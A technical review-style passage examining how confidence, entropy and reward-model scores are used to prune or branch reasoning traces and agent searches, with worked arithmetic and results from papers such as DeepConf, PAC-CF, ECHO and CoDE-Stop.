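Suppose 300 of 512 traces reach the right answer, the other 212 all reach the same wrong one, and the filter keeps 51. For the wrong answer to win, at least 26 of the 51 must support it, leaving at most 25 that are right. The filter has then kept at least 12.3 per cent of the wrong traces ($f \geq 0.123$) and at most 8.3 per cent of the right ones ($t \leq 0.083$), so pruning has raised the error rate on this problem. The confidence weights could in principle change the outcome by themselves, but weighting without filtering changed Fu and colleagues' average accuracy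 by only 0.2 points. The problems whose answers changed from right to wrong after filtering are therefore good evidence that the filter sometimes selects confidently wrong traces.

By the same reasoning, when a vote changes from wrong to right, the right traces survived at a higher rate than the wrong ones that had been winning. DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT25 suggests that this happened on about four problems.

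We learn much less from an unchanged vote, because the share of wrong traces can rise without changing the result. If 400 of 512 traces are right, and 30 of the 51 kept after filtering are right, the majority vote is correct before and after filtering, but the share of wrong traces rises from 22 to 41 per cent. That increase would matter to an agent that has to carry out one of the remaining runs, because it can't take a vote over actions it has already taken, such as payments.

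Fu and colleagues finished and graded every trace in the pool, so they had the data to measure $t$ and $f$ for each problem. Instead, they published a comparison of confidence between right and wrong traces on HMMT25, pooled over all 30 problems. Right traces tend to score higher, especially on tail confidence and on the mean of the lowest tenth of windows. Part of that difference may come from some problems being easier than others.

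### How many traces survive

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of traces that the filter keeps, using the lowest-window score. DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT25 rose steadily as the filter became stricter, from 69.9 per cent when it kept 90 per cent of traces to 73.4 when it kept half and 79.0 when it kept a tenth. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME25 fell at the same three settings, from 82.7 per cent to 79.5 and then 77.9. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on HMMT25 peaked at 67.3 per cent when the filter kept a quarter of traces and fell to 64.4 when it kept a tenth. These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best result over several voting sizes, and a user could not have identified the best size without the answers.

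A second drawback of a strict filter is that it leaves fewer votes. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's traces are right and the rest share one wrong answer. A majority vote over 128 random traces is then right about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent for 51 traces and about 77 per cent for 13. Discarding traces can help only if the confidence score is informative enough to make up for that loss.

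In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) tested DeepConf's filters on such a small pool. They sampled 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, so keeping a tenth of them left about 13. They drew 300 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam).

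| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Keep 90% by tail confidence | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Keep 10% by tail confidence | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Keep 10% by lowest tenth of windows | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

Keeping 90 per cent of the traces changed the result by at most one question. Keeping only the 10 per cent with the highest tail confidence led to three fewer correct answers on each mathematics set and 21 fewer on MMLU. Liu and colleagues think the smaller pool caused these losses, and do not take their result as evidence against filtering in general. The arithmetic partly supports their explanation, but they did not compare the filtered vote with a vote over 13 randomly chosen traces, so poor ranking by confidence could also explain the loss on MMLU.

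Their own method keeps all 128 traces. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a trace's answer is correct from its sequence of confidence values, then weighted the votes by its predictions. This beat the majority vote by 0.3 to 0.7 points, or one to two questions. Even a score trained on graded examples therefore added little to a large vote.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, used DeepConf as a baseline with even fewer traces. With eight samples from a model of half a billion parameters, DeepConf scored 33.4 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 31.6 per cent for a plain vote at a sampling temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the plain vote to 41.3 per cent, a much larger gain than filtering gave.

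### Wrong answers among the most confident traces

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, examined the traces that a confidence filter would keep. They tested nine open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and common sense, with 16 traces per problem. They measured a trace's confidence as the average probability of the least probable 10% of its tokens. For each model and benchmark, they ranked the traces from all problems together by confidence and recorded how many of the most confident ones were right.

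| Model | Accuracy of top 50% | Accuracy of top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The most confident tenth of traces was more accurate than the most confident half for six of the nine models, and less accurate for the last three in the table. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-Math's wrong traces had higher average confidence than its right ones. If a filter used this score across the whole benchmark, making it stricter would increase the share of wrong traces among those it kept.

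The single list mixes traces from different problems, so these figures measure pooled discrimination. The top tenth included hard problems as well as easy ones. On average, 64 per cent of problems contributed at least one trace, and 22 per cent of the selected traces came from problems that the model solved at most four times in 16. But a model can be very confident on a problem it always gets wrong, which would lower the accuracy of the top tenth even if confidence ranked traces from the same problem well. The top tenth can also be accurate when confidence ranks traces from the same problem poorly. Liu and colleagues used the first model in the table, and keeping the most confident tenth for each question lowered the accuracy of the vote. The two experiments used different questions and confidence scores, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would be expected if much of the signal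 reflects difficulty.

Pathak and colleagues also found that repetition can make a poor trace look confident. Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces gave a short correct solution and then repeated the same text. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens get high probabilities. A language model that graded the reasoning gave the most confident tenth of this model's traces an average of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most confident half. An agent that keeps repeating a failed action might look confident for the same reason.

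Wrong answers can also score highly because of their subject matter. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of DeepConf's token confidence to wrong answers from five datasets. It counted a wrong answer as very confident if its score was in the top quarter of all wrong answers. This definition fixes the overall share at a quarter, so the result shows only how very confident errors are distributed across the datasets. A large share of the wrong answers to AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 were very confident.

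This seems to reflect high confidence on mathematics in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-8B's mean confidence was 0.91 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of legal questions, but 63 per cent of its AIME answers were right, compared with 76 per cent of its legal answers. Zhou and colleagues measured higher scores for digits and mathematical symbols, which may explain part of the difference in confidence. A fixed cutoff for both subjects would tend to keep wrong mathematics and discard correct legal reasoning. DeepConf avoids this error by setting a new threshold for each problem.

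DeepSeek-8B also gained the most from filtering in Fu and colleagues' tests. Ranking attempts by confidence can still be useful when wrong answers are very confident, because right answers to the same problem may be even more confident. Gani and colleagues did not compare attempts at the same problem or test any pruning rule. They did find that their results depended on how they measured confidence. When they measured it by whether the model would write consistent steps again, the legal questions stood out for confident errors.

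### Confidence partway through a trace

Discarding traces early saves the most computation, but early confidence may be a poor basis for choosing which to discard. When Fu and colleagues ranked traces by confidence over the first tenth of their tokens and kept the top 10 per cent, average accuracy was 81.9 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for a majority vote. Ranking by confidence over the last tenth gave 84.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues likewise found that confidence near the end of a trace generally best separated correct traces from incorrect ones.

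Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*. They interrupted a model at points in its reasoning, such as each "Wait", made it state an answer and recorded the average probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. On AIME problems, early confidence separated right traces from wrong ones better than late confidence did, because confidence eventually rose on wrong traces too.

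The two results may be compatible. Fu and colleagues measured confidence in the running text, while Hosseini and colleagues measured it in an interim answer. A model that is sure of its interim answer after a few steps is probably working on a problem it finds easy. Since Hosseini and colleagues compared traces across problems, early confidence may have separated easy problems from hard ones, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

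Their method, CoDE-Stop, uses these interim answers to end a single trace. It stops when confidence in the answer reaches a threshold that starts at 0.90 and soon rises to 0.95. It also stops when the trace has been unstable for too long. If $c_i$ is the confidence at step $i$ and $T_i$ is that step's position in tokens, the instability score after $k$ steps is

$$D_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\left(1+\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right),$$

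where $v_i=1$ if $2c_i-c_{i-1}<0.55$ and $v_i=0$ otherwise. A fall in confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 counts as unstable, because $2\times 0.6-0.7=0.5$. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 does not. Early instability counts for more, and the score keeps growing with the length of the trace.

The score works in large part because it rises with trace length. In the AIME tests, correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights so that longer traces stopped accumulating higher scores, almost all of the token savings disappeared.

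Unlike DeepConf, CoDE-Stop always returns an answer from the trace it stops. Across four open-weight models, it used 19 to 43 per cent fewer tokens than full reasoning and lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The largest drop in accuracy on a single benchmark was from 65.2 to 54.2 per cent, for Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond.

Most of that loss probably came from stopping when the model was confident. DEER, an earlier method that stops only on high confidence, scored 56.0 per cent on the same traces. So in at least 9 per cent of them, Qwen3-14B was highly confident in a wrong interim answer but would have reached the right one if it had continued. A search that ranked the model's partial traces by interim confidence could have favoured these traces for answers it would later have abandoned. DEER's loss on this benchmark was smaller for the other three models, between 0.4 and 2.8 points.

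## Experiments that prune or branch inside a search tree

DeepConf's offline filter ranks traces that already have an answer, while a tree search ranks partial runs. The score of a partial run covers only the steps so far, and the step that decides success may still be ahead. Dropping a branch is also hard to undo, since the search can return to it only if it happens to generate it again. Because the search chooses at every step, the risk of losing a correct branch grows with each choice, as in the earlier example of repeated pruning.

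*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) was an early attempt to establish how accurate the scores must be. It compared tree search with re-ranking, in which a model writes complete candidates and an evaluator picks one. Tree search did clearly better only when the evaluator was at least 90 per cent accurate. That figure is specific to the models and tasks of the time, but tree search still needs accurate scores. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, lists reward quality and computing cost as the two major bottlenecks of tree search, and reports that learned reward models still lag behind perfect verifiers.

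### Ranking errors that averaging does not remove

*PAC-CF* measured how often an evaluator's scores would lead a search to drop the best candidate. The test used 24 problems, each of which was to find the shortest tour through 50 randomly placed cities. An exact solver found the optimal tour, which gave the correct next city at every point along it. At selected points, the open-weight model Ministral-3-14B scored eight possible next cities, up to 16 times each. These eight candidates form a frontier, the set from which a search decides what to keep.

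The test used 96 control frontiers spread over the tours and 87 conflict frontiers, where the optimal next city was not the nearest one. The table shows how often pruning by the average of 16 scores would drop the optimal city. The first row gives the rate for a random choice.

| | Keep 4 of 8 | Keep 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 25% |
| Control frontiers | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Conflict frontiers | 64.4% | 39.1% |

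The evaluator was no better than chance at keeping the optimal city on control frontiers, and worse than chance on conflict frontiers. But conflict frontiers are a selected subset, consisting of exactly the points where an evaluator that simply prefers nearby cities would fail. The control figures are therefore a better guide than the 64.4 per cent figure to the error rate over a whole tour.

Averaging more scores removed noise but didn't improve the ranking. On conflict frontiers, averaging 16 scores instead of using one reduced the optimal city's average shortfall behind the top candidate from 20.5 to 12.3 points. Its average rank stayed at 5.11, worse than the 4.5 for random ranking. If the search had kept four candidates, it would have dropped the optimal city at one or more conflict frontiers in each of the 24 problems. The test counts any departure from the optimal tour as a loss, so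 the search might still have found a tour almost as short.

All these figures concern evaluator scores. *PAC-CF* did not test token entropy or any other measure of the model's own uncertainty. Its results show how much a persistent ranking error can harm pruning, but not how often ranking by confidence leads to such errors.

### How large a gap justifies dropping a branch

*PAC-CF*'s theory assumes that the evaluator's average score for a candidate can be wrong by up to $L$ points in either direction, no matter how many scores are averaged. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between the best candidate and a worse one. In the worst case, bias lowers the best candidate's average score by $L$ and raises the other's by $L$, so the observed gap approaches $\Delta-2L$ as more scores are averaged.

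A search sees only the observed gap. To be sure that bias did not create it, the search must require a gap of more than $2L$ before dropping the lower candidate. The worse candidate is therefore certain to fail this test eventually only if $\Delta-2L>2L$, or

$$\Delta-4L>0.$$

The left-hand side is the certifiable gap. With a bias of up to 5 points, repeated scoring can guarantee a safe deletion only if the true difference exceeds 20 points. If the difference is $2L$ or less, the scores may contain no information about which candidate is better. For example, two candidates with true values of 70 and 60 could both average 65, and the scores would look the same if the values were swapped.

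Nobody knows $L$ for a real evaluator, so in practice the method estimates a safe margin from data. In the number puzzle described earlier, the three branches score 82, 80 and 76, so keeping every branch within 6 points of the top score would preserve the one that leads to a solution.

The method sets the margin in four steps:

1. Run the search on 60 tasks without the new pruning rule, and record the average of four evaluator scores for each candidate.
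2. After each run, use a verifier to mark the candidates that led to a solution.
3. At every frontier with a marked candidate, measure how far the best marked candidate scored below the leader.
4. Record the largest shortfall for each task, sort the 60 values and take the 58th as the margin $\hat\tau$.

In later searches, a candidate $a$ with score $s(a)$ survives if

$$\max_b s(b)-s(a)\le\hat\tau.$$

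If a new task comes from the same source as the 60 tasks, there is a probability of at least $58/61$, or about 95 per cent, that at least one good candidate stays within the margin at every relevant frontier.

That guarantee covers only the frontiers that the original search would have visited, and pruning sends the search to different ones. The guarantee also excludes tasks on which the original search never had a candidate leading to a solution, and it protects only one good candidate, which may not be the best. A developer who changes the evaluator, the search method or the kind of task has to calibrate again, with a verifier that can label the candidates.

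Good candidates usually survived even after pruning had changed the search. With a limit of 100 model requests per task, at least one good candidate remained at every relevant frontier in 461 of 473 runs on number puzzles and 494 of 495 runs on block-stacking plans.

The margins that made the rule safe also meant that it pruned little. For the number puzzles they were 20 to 50 points, and in the recorded searches available for four search methods they would have removed only 5 to 13 per cent of candidates. For LATS, the rule was selective, removing 8.2 per cent of all candidates but only 1.5 per cent of those that could lead to a solution. For ToolChain*, it removed 12.9 per cent of all candidates and 12.3 per cent of those that could lead to a solution, little better than random deletion. For LevinTS, the figures were 4.6 and 7.3 per cent, so pruning would have increased the share of dead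 ends. These rates pool frontiers from different puzzles, and differences between puzzles may explain part of the pattern.

The main experiment tested five search methods on number puzzles, block-stacking plans and plans for using software tools. On average, the calibrated rule cut model requests by 6 to 9 per cent and tokens by 7 to 10 per cent. With a limit of 100 requests per task, performance rose by 1.1 points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 1.9). With a limit of 500, it rose by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

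Most of the improvement came from ToolTree, whose performance rose by 4.4 points. ToolTree normally keeps a fixed number of candidates, and the calibrated margin replaced that cutoff. For the other four methods the margin was an additional filter, and their average change ranged from +0.3 to −0.9 points depending on the request limit. This supports replacing a fixed number of candidates with a calibrated margin, but not adding pruning to a search that works without it. The same four steps would work with a confidence score in place of the evaluator's score, and would directly measure how far good branches can fall behind the most confident one.

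### Model confidence compared with a reward model

In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the same searches with two scorers. One was the average log-probability of the run so far, which measures the model's own confidence. The other was a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy in per cent with log-probability, then with the reward model.

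| Model and search | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | 89.2 / 91.3 | 57.0 / 59.3 | 6.7 / 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Monte Carlo tree search | 90.1 / 92.0 | 61.4 / 63.0 | 7.8 / 8.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search | 98.0 / 97.5 | 86.7 / 86.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo tree search | 98.0 / 98.0 | 88.0 / 84.0 | 26.7 / 16.0 |

The reward model beat log-probability by 1 to 2 points in all six comparisons with Llama, but log-probability matched or beat it in all six with Qwen. This is probably because the reward model was a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A reward model of that size may help when it scores the outputs of a model equally large, but add nothing to log-probability when that model is four times as large.

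Some of the differences are weak evidence. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so Llama's differences amount to less than one problem and Qwen's largest to about three. On MATH-500, Qwen's tree search used 134,000 tokens per problem with log-probability and 28,000 with the reward model, which may have contributed to the 4-point gap. The two searches used similar numbers of tokens on AIME24.

The comparison shows that pruning by the model's own confidence is not always worse than pruning by a reward model. It does not show that either is better than no search, because Huang and colleagues give no result for a single answer generated without search. Dalal and colleagues found that, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, search guided by perplexity did not improve on such an answer. The final answers in the table also come from a majority vote over the surviving runs, which can hide a rise in the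 share of those runs that are wrong.

### When sibling steps agree

Huang and colleagues also propose a way to spend less on a search by measuring how different its candidate steps are. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Allocation, converts each of the $B$ candidates at a step into a vector $e_i$ that represents its content. It then averages the dissimilarity over all pairs:

$$\hat U=\binom{B}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr).$$

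If the candidates are nearly the same, $\hat U$ is close to zero, and the method keeps only the two with the highest scores and generates two continuations from each instead of four. If the candidates differ, it keeps them all. The method therefore uses the candidates' similarity to decide how many branches to keep and their scores to decide which ones.

This is almost the reverse of pruning by uncertainty. It removes branches at steps where the model seems sure, because those branches tend to be redundant. When Huang and colleagues sampled continuations from the same point in a solution to a grade-school problem, most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95. In the same pilot test, steps with more varied candidates tended to lead to correct answers more often. A search that abandoned those steps as too uncertain would have dropped some of its more promising branches.

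For Qwen3-32B with log-probability as the scorer, the method cut the tokens used by tree search on MATH-500 from 134,000 to 14,000 per problem, and accuracy went from 88 to 89 per cent. With Llama, beam search lost up to 2.2 points of accuracy.

Sibling candidates can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose all four candidates in the flight-booking agent's search look for tickets on the earlier Friday. Because they are so similar, the method keeps two of them and halves the number of continuations from each. Dropping two copies of the same mistake is harmless in itself, but fewer continuations give the agent fewer chances to notice the ambiguity and go back to the customer.

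The result could be worse if three candidates use the earlier date and the fourth uses the later one. The texts differ by a digit or two, so their vectors may be almost identical. The method would then treat the step as settled and keep two candidates based on their scores. If the score is log-probability, both will probably contain the common misreading. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may fail for steps that differ only in a digit or a sign, and that it doesn't limit the chance of discarding a correct branch. They also note that the entropy in their analysis measures uncertainty about the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right.

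Another risk is that the method's cutoff is relative. At each step, the method rescales the dissimilarities of all current branches so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then treats branches below 0.5 as certain. At least one branch will therefore nearly always count as certain, even on a problem where every branch is uncertain.

### Branching where entropy is high

Several methods use uncertainty to add branches. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a model write complete answers, then generate new endings from just before the tokens the model was least certain about. They tested this on 500 competition mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, counting a problem as solved if at least one answer was right.

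| Method | Problems solved, smaller budget | Tokens | Problems solved, larger budget | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch at uncertain tokens | 56.9% | 22,268 | 71.0% | 77,768 |
| Branch at random tokens | 54.8% | 24,213 | 70.0% | 89,452 |
| Independent answers | 52.4% | 19,858 | 67.4% | 79,367 |

Branching at uncertain tokens used fewer tokens than branching at random ones, but solved only 5 to 10 more problems (1 to 2 percentage points). Random branching alone produced at least half of the improvement over independent answers, though it used more tokens.

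Hou and colleagues use "entropy" to mean the negative log-probability of the token the model chose, which can differ greatly from the actual entropy. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is 0.10 whichever it picks. The negative log-probability is 0.02 if it picks the likely token and 3.9 if it picks the unlikely one. The method therefore also branches where the model was nearly certain but random sampling produced an unlikely token. Going back to just before that token gives the model a chance to correct the slip.

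*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses true token entropy. While the model is writing, the search branches at tokens whose entropy is in the top fifth and whose importance is high according to the model's attention scores. It follows the most probable tokens at each of these points until the tree has 20 endings. In 21 comparisons, covering three Qwen2.5 models on seven sets of questions, the 20 endings included a right answer more often than 20 independent samples did in 15 and less often in two. For the smallest model on MATH-500, random branching at the same rate did significantly worse, which indicates that it matters where the search branches.

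These gains are a reason not to drop runs at uncertain tokens. But success here means that at least one ending was right, and the results do not show that a search could identify that ending without a verifier.

*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's token entropy to decide when to branch. Before each step, the method checks whether entropy is above a threshold of 1.5 or 2 bits. If it is, the model writes five continuations, and otherwise it writes one. A reward model then scores all the candidates, and the method keeps the best three by that score alone, without using entropy.

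Of 50 entropy spikes they examined, 39 led to a flawed step. They give no matching count for low-entropy steps, but if the flaw rate there is much lower, a spike would be a good sign that the next step will go wrong. The steps before it could still be sound, so this finding supports dropping uncertain runs less than it first appears to. Rewriting only the step after the spike would keep the earlier work that dropping the run discards.

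Compared with a beam search that branches at every step, the gated version was more accurate in 18 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, less accurate in 10 and equal in two. It was also 31 to 75 per cent faster. Skipping alternatives at confident steps reduced accuracy little, if at all, on average. But the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, lost 6.4 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on one of the finance exams, perhaps because a model that weak makes more errors at confident steps. There was no comparison with branching at random steps, so part of the result could come from branching less often.

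The same experiment shows that pruning by a reward model can lower a good model's accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B was right 92.7 per cent of the time with ordinary decoding but only 88.3 per cent with full beam search, a loss of about 59 questions out of 1,319. With entropy gating, accuracy was 92.2 per cent. The gate gives the reward model fewer alternatives, and so probably fewer chances to replace a correct step with a wrong one.

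### Uncertainty in the scorer

A reward model can be uncertain too, especially about reasoning unlike its training examples. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, estimate this uncertainty by scoring each step several times, with a different random part of the reward model's network switched off each time. If the scores vary widely, the reward model's training did not determine how to grade that step.

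In one real beam search, the reward model gave a step with a calculation error a score of 0.85 and a correct step 0.76. A search using only these scores would have kept the wrong step. The variances were 0.032 and 0.001, or standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.03, so the wrong step's lead of 0.09 was only half the standard deviation of its own score. Checking the reward model's uncertainty could expose a confidently wrong step that the language model's own entropy would not reveal, because the two measures come from different models.

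Song and colleagues also prove how such errors accumulate. Suppose that at each of $T$ steps there is a probability $\varepsilon$ of meeting an unfamiliar candidate, that the search then chooses wrongly with a probability of at least $\rho$, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least $d$. The expected loss is then at least

$$T\,\varepsilon\,\rho\,d.$$

With 20 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $d=0.05$, the search loses at least 5 percentage points.

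They prove a better result for a search that averages $K_t$ scores for each candidate at step $t$ and adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/K_t}$. If $K_t$ grows in proportion to $t$, the loss grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it cannot change their order. The improvement comes entirely from averaging, and the proof assumes that the average is correct. In the route problems in *PAC-CF*, averaging 16 scores left the order as bad as before, although that evaluator was a different kind of model and the repetition worked differently.

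If the bonus had grown with a candidate's own variance, it would have widened the wrong step's lead in the example. The actual system instead rescores promising but uncertain candidates before choosing. Song and colleagues report that it was more accurate than other search methods on MATH-500 and AIME24 with several Qwen and Llama models. The method suits open-weight reward models because switching off parts of a network requires access to its internals.

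### Training on the branches that survive

In *ECHO*, unlike in the experiments described so far, a pruning error can affect the model as well as the current search, because the surviving runs become training data. The method has no access to correct answers, so it treats the answer that wins a majority vote as correct. It gives a reward of 1 to runs that reached that answer and 0 to the rest, then adjusts the model to make the rewarded runs more likely.

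The search prunes branches before the vote. It stops a branch when its smoothed confidence falls below a minimum, when its recent confidence is low and has declined for three steps in a row, or when its entropy has risen sharply for three steps in a row.

This arrangement could reinforce confident errors. Suppose 34 of 64 runs would reach the right answer and the other 30 would all reach the same wrong one. If pruning removes half of the right runs for high uncertainty but only a fifth of the wrong ones, 17 right runs and 24 wrong ones remain, and the wrong answer wins a vote it would otherwise have lost. Training then makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer and probably more confident in it, so the next round of pruning would be even less likely to remove the runs that reach it.

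*ECHO* has safeguards against learning too quickly from early votes. It caps updates from confident runs more tightly and gives uncertain tokens more weight. These measures slow the damage from a wrong vote, but the search still rewards whichever answer won the vote.

The published results suggest that training on mathematics does not usually cause such a spiral. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024 problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 47.1 to 55.3 per cent, averaged over five benchmarks. This share should have fallen if training had made the model repeat wrong answers on many problems. Qwen3-8B scored 53.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 95.4 per cent on MATH-500, close to the 55.2 and 93.4 per cent it scored when trained with known answers.

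Two failures reported in the same work fit the worry better. First, strict pruning can remove correct runs during long derivations with low confidence. When the minimum confidence rose from 0.4 to 1.2, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved in 16 attempts fell from 30.0 to 16.7 per cent. The difference is only four problems, and an unusually lenient minimum of 0.2 also gave 16.7 per cent, so the threshold's effect is uncertain. The length of the window over which confidence is averaged showed a clearer pattern. Lengthening it from 2 to 8 steps raised the share of AMC problems solved from 60.2 to 75.9 per cent, probably because a brief dip in confidence no longer ended a run.

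The other failure occurs when the vote settles on a wrong answer. After training on reading-comprehension and logic questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 91.6 to 89.2 per cent on MATH-500 and from 70.2 to 69.2 per cent on GPQA. *ECHO* attributes such losses to votes dominated by incorrect runs. The losses could also come from the change of subject, since training on one kind of question can weaken a model on another.

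A direct test would run the pruned branches to completion and take the vote with and without them. On problems with known answers, this would show how often pruning turns a correct training label into a wrong one. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether the confident errors become harder to remove.

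## Measurements of confidence over long agent runs

A confidence score for each step of a run does not determine how likely the whole run is to succeed. Suppose a run has twenty steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and the run succeeds only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the success rate is $0.95^{20}=0.36$. If the errors all fall in the same 5 per cent of runs, the other 95 per cent succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, equally likely to be at any of the twenty steps, each step is still right 95 per cent of the time but no run succeeds. An agent that states 95 per cent confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated step by step in all three cases.

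### From steps to runs

Lin and colleagues define the two kinds of calibration separately. Step calibration applies the usual definition to each step, requiring that a share $p$ of the steps with a stated confidence of $p$ meet the goal set for that step.

For the run, let $Y=1$ if the whole task succeeds, and let $\hat R(h_t)$ be a forecast of that success, based on the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. It is calibrated if

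$$\Pr(Y=1\mid \hat R(h_t)=r)=r$$

for each step number $t$ separately, counting only the runs that last that long. Without the separate condition for each step, forecasts that are too low early in a run could cancel out forecasts that are too high later.

Their first proposition is that multiplying calibrated step confidences does not always give a calibrated forecast for the run. The proof uses two steps that depend on a single coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product of the confidences is one quarter. But half of all runs succeed if both steps succeed on heads, and none succeed if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

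The second proposition limits the error from multiplying the steps' success rates. Let $p_k$ be the success rate of step $k$, $R_{k-1}$ the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and $q_k$ the success rate of step $k$ when they did. For a run of $T$ steps with overall success rate $R$,

$$\Bigl|R-\prod_{k=1}^{T}p_k\Bigr|\le\sum_{k=2}^{T}|q_k-p_k|,\qquad q_k-p_k=\rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1},$$

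where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and an error-free record before it, and $\sigma_k^2=p_k(1-p_k)$ is the variance of success at that step. The square root is 0.33 when 90 per cent of runs are still free of errors and 3 when only 10 per cent are. The same correlation therefore matters nine times as much late in a long run.

Lin and colleagues measured these quantities in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of 134 games. An expert planner computed how many steps remained to the goal, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that number. Multiplying the step success rates predicted that 49 per cent of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps and 14 per cent after 50, but the observed rates were 62 and 27 per cent. Errors therefore clustered in some runs. Part of this clustering remained among repeated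 runs of the same game, which share its difficulty, so one error probably makes another more likely. The within-game correlation was only 0.035 with this definition of an error, but 0.395 when any step that did not bring the agent closer to the goal counted as an error.

Overconfidence at individual steps can matter more than correlation between errors. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences to get a confidence for each chain. The calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 per question to 0.36–0.53 per chain. In the one condition where errors were correlated, compounded overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the miscalibration as the correlation did.

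Both propositions assume that a run fails if and only if one of its steps fails, which is not true of real agents. Of Qwen's 512 runs, 201 contained a step labelled wrong, and a tenth of these still succeeded. About 250 runs failed, so roughly 70 must have failed without any such step, presumably because the agent used up its steps without getting closer to the goal.

Qwen's stated confidence in its action averaged 0.86 at the first wrong step. Over the first ten steps of all runs, its average confidence was at least 0.225 below its actual success rate per step, which means it was no higher than 0.775. The model therefore seems to have been more confident than usual when it first went wrong. In about 60 per cent of the runs with an error, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but usually with too few steps left to finish the task.

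### Last, average or lowest confidence

To rank runs, a search has to combine each run's step confidences into one number. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to do this on 140 ALFWorld games and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated online store. Runs had a limit of 50 steps, and the agent stated a confidence from 0 to 1 at each step. They used seven closed and open models in the paper, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but the main results tables do not list the model used for this comparison.

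| Summary of a run | ALFWorld AUROC | ALFWorld ECE | WebShop AUROC | WebShop ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.913 | 0.306 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| Average | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
| Lowest step | 0.667 | 0.255 | 0.608 | 0.329 |

On ALFWorld, confidence at the last step ranked runs best but was the worst calibrated. Comparing finished runs by that confidence would have worked well, while keeping every run above a fixed cutoff could have kept many failed ones.

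The last step's confidence probably has a high AUROC in large part because of when it is measured. A successful ALFWorld run ends when the agent completes the task, so its last confidence is measured when the agent is about to succeed. A failed run often ends at the step limit, with the agent still searching. A search that prunes runs halfway through has only the confidence from the latest step so far, which may be far less informative.

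A run's lowest step confidence tends to fall as the run gets longer. If each step independently has a 5 per cent chance of low confidence, a ten-step run has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one such step, and a fifty-step run has a 92 per cent chance. Ranking runs by their lowest step confidence therefore penalises long runs.

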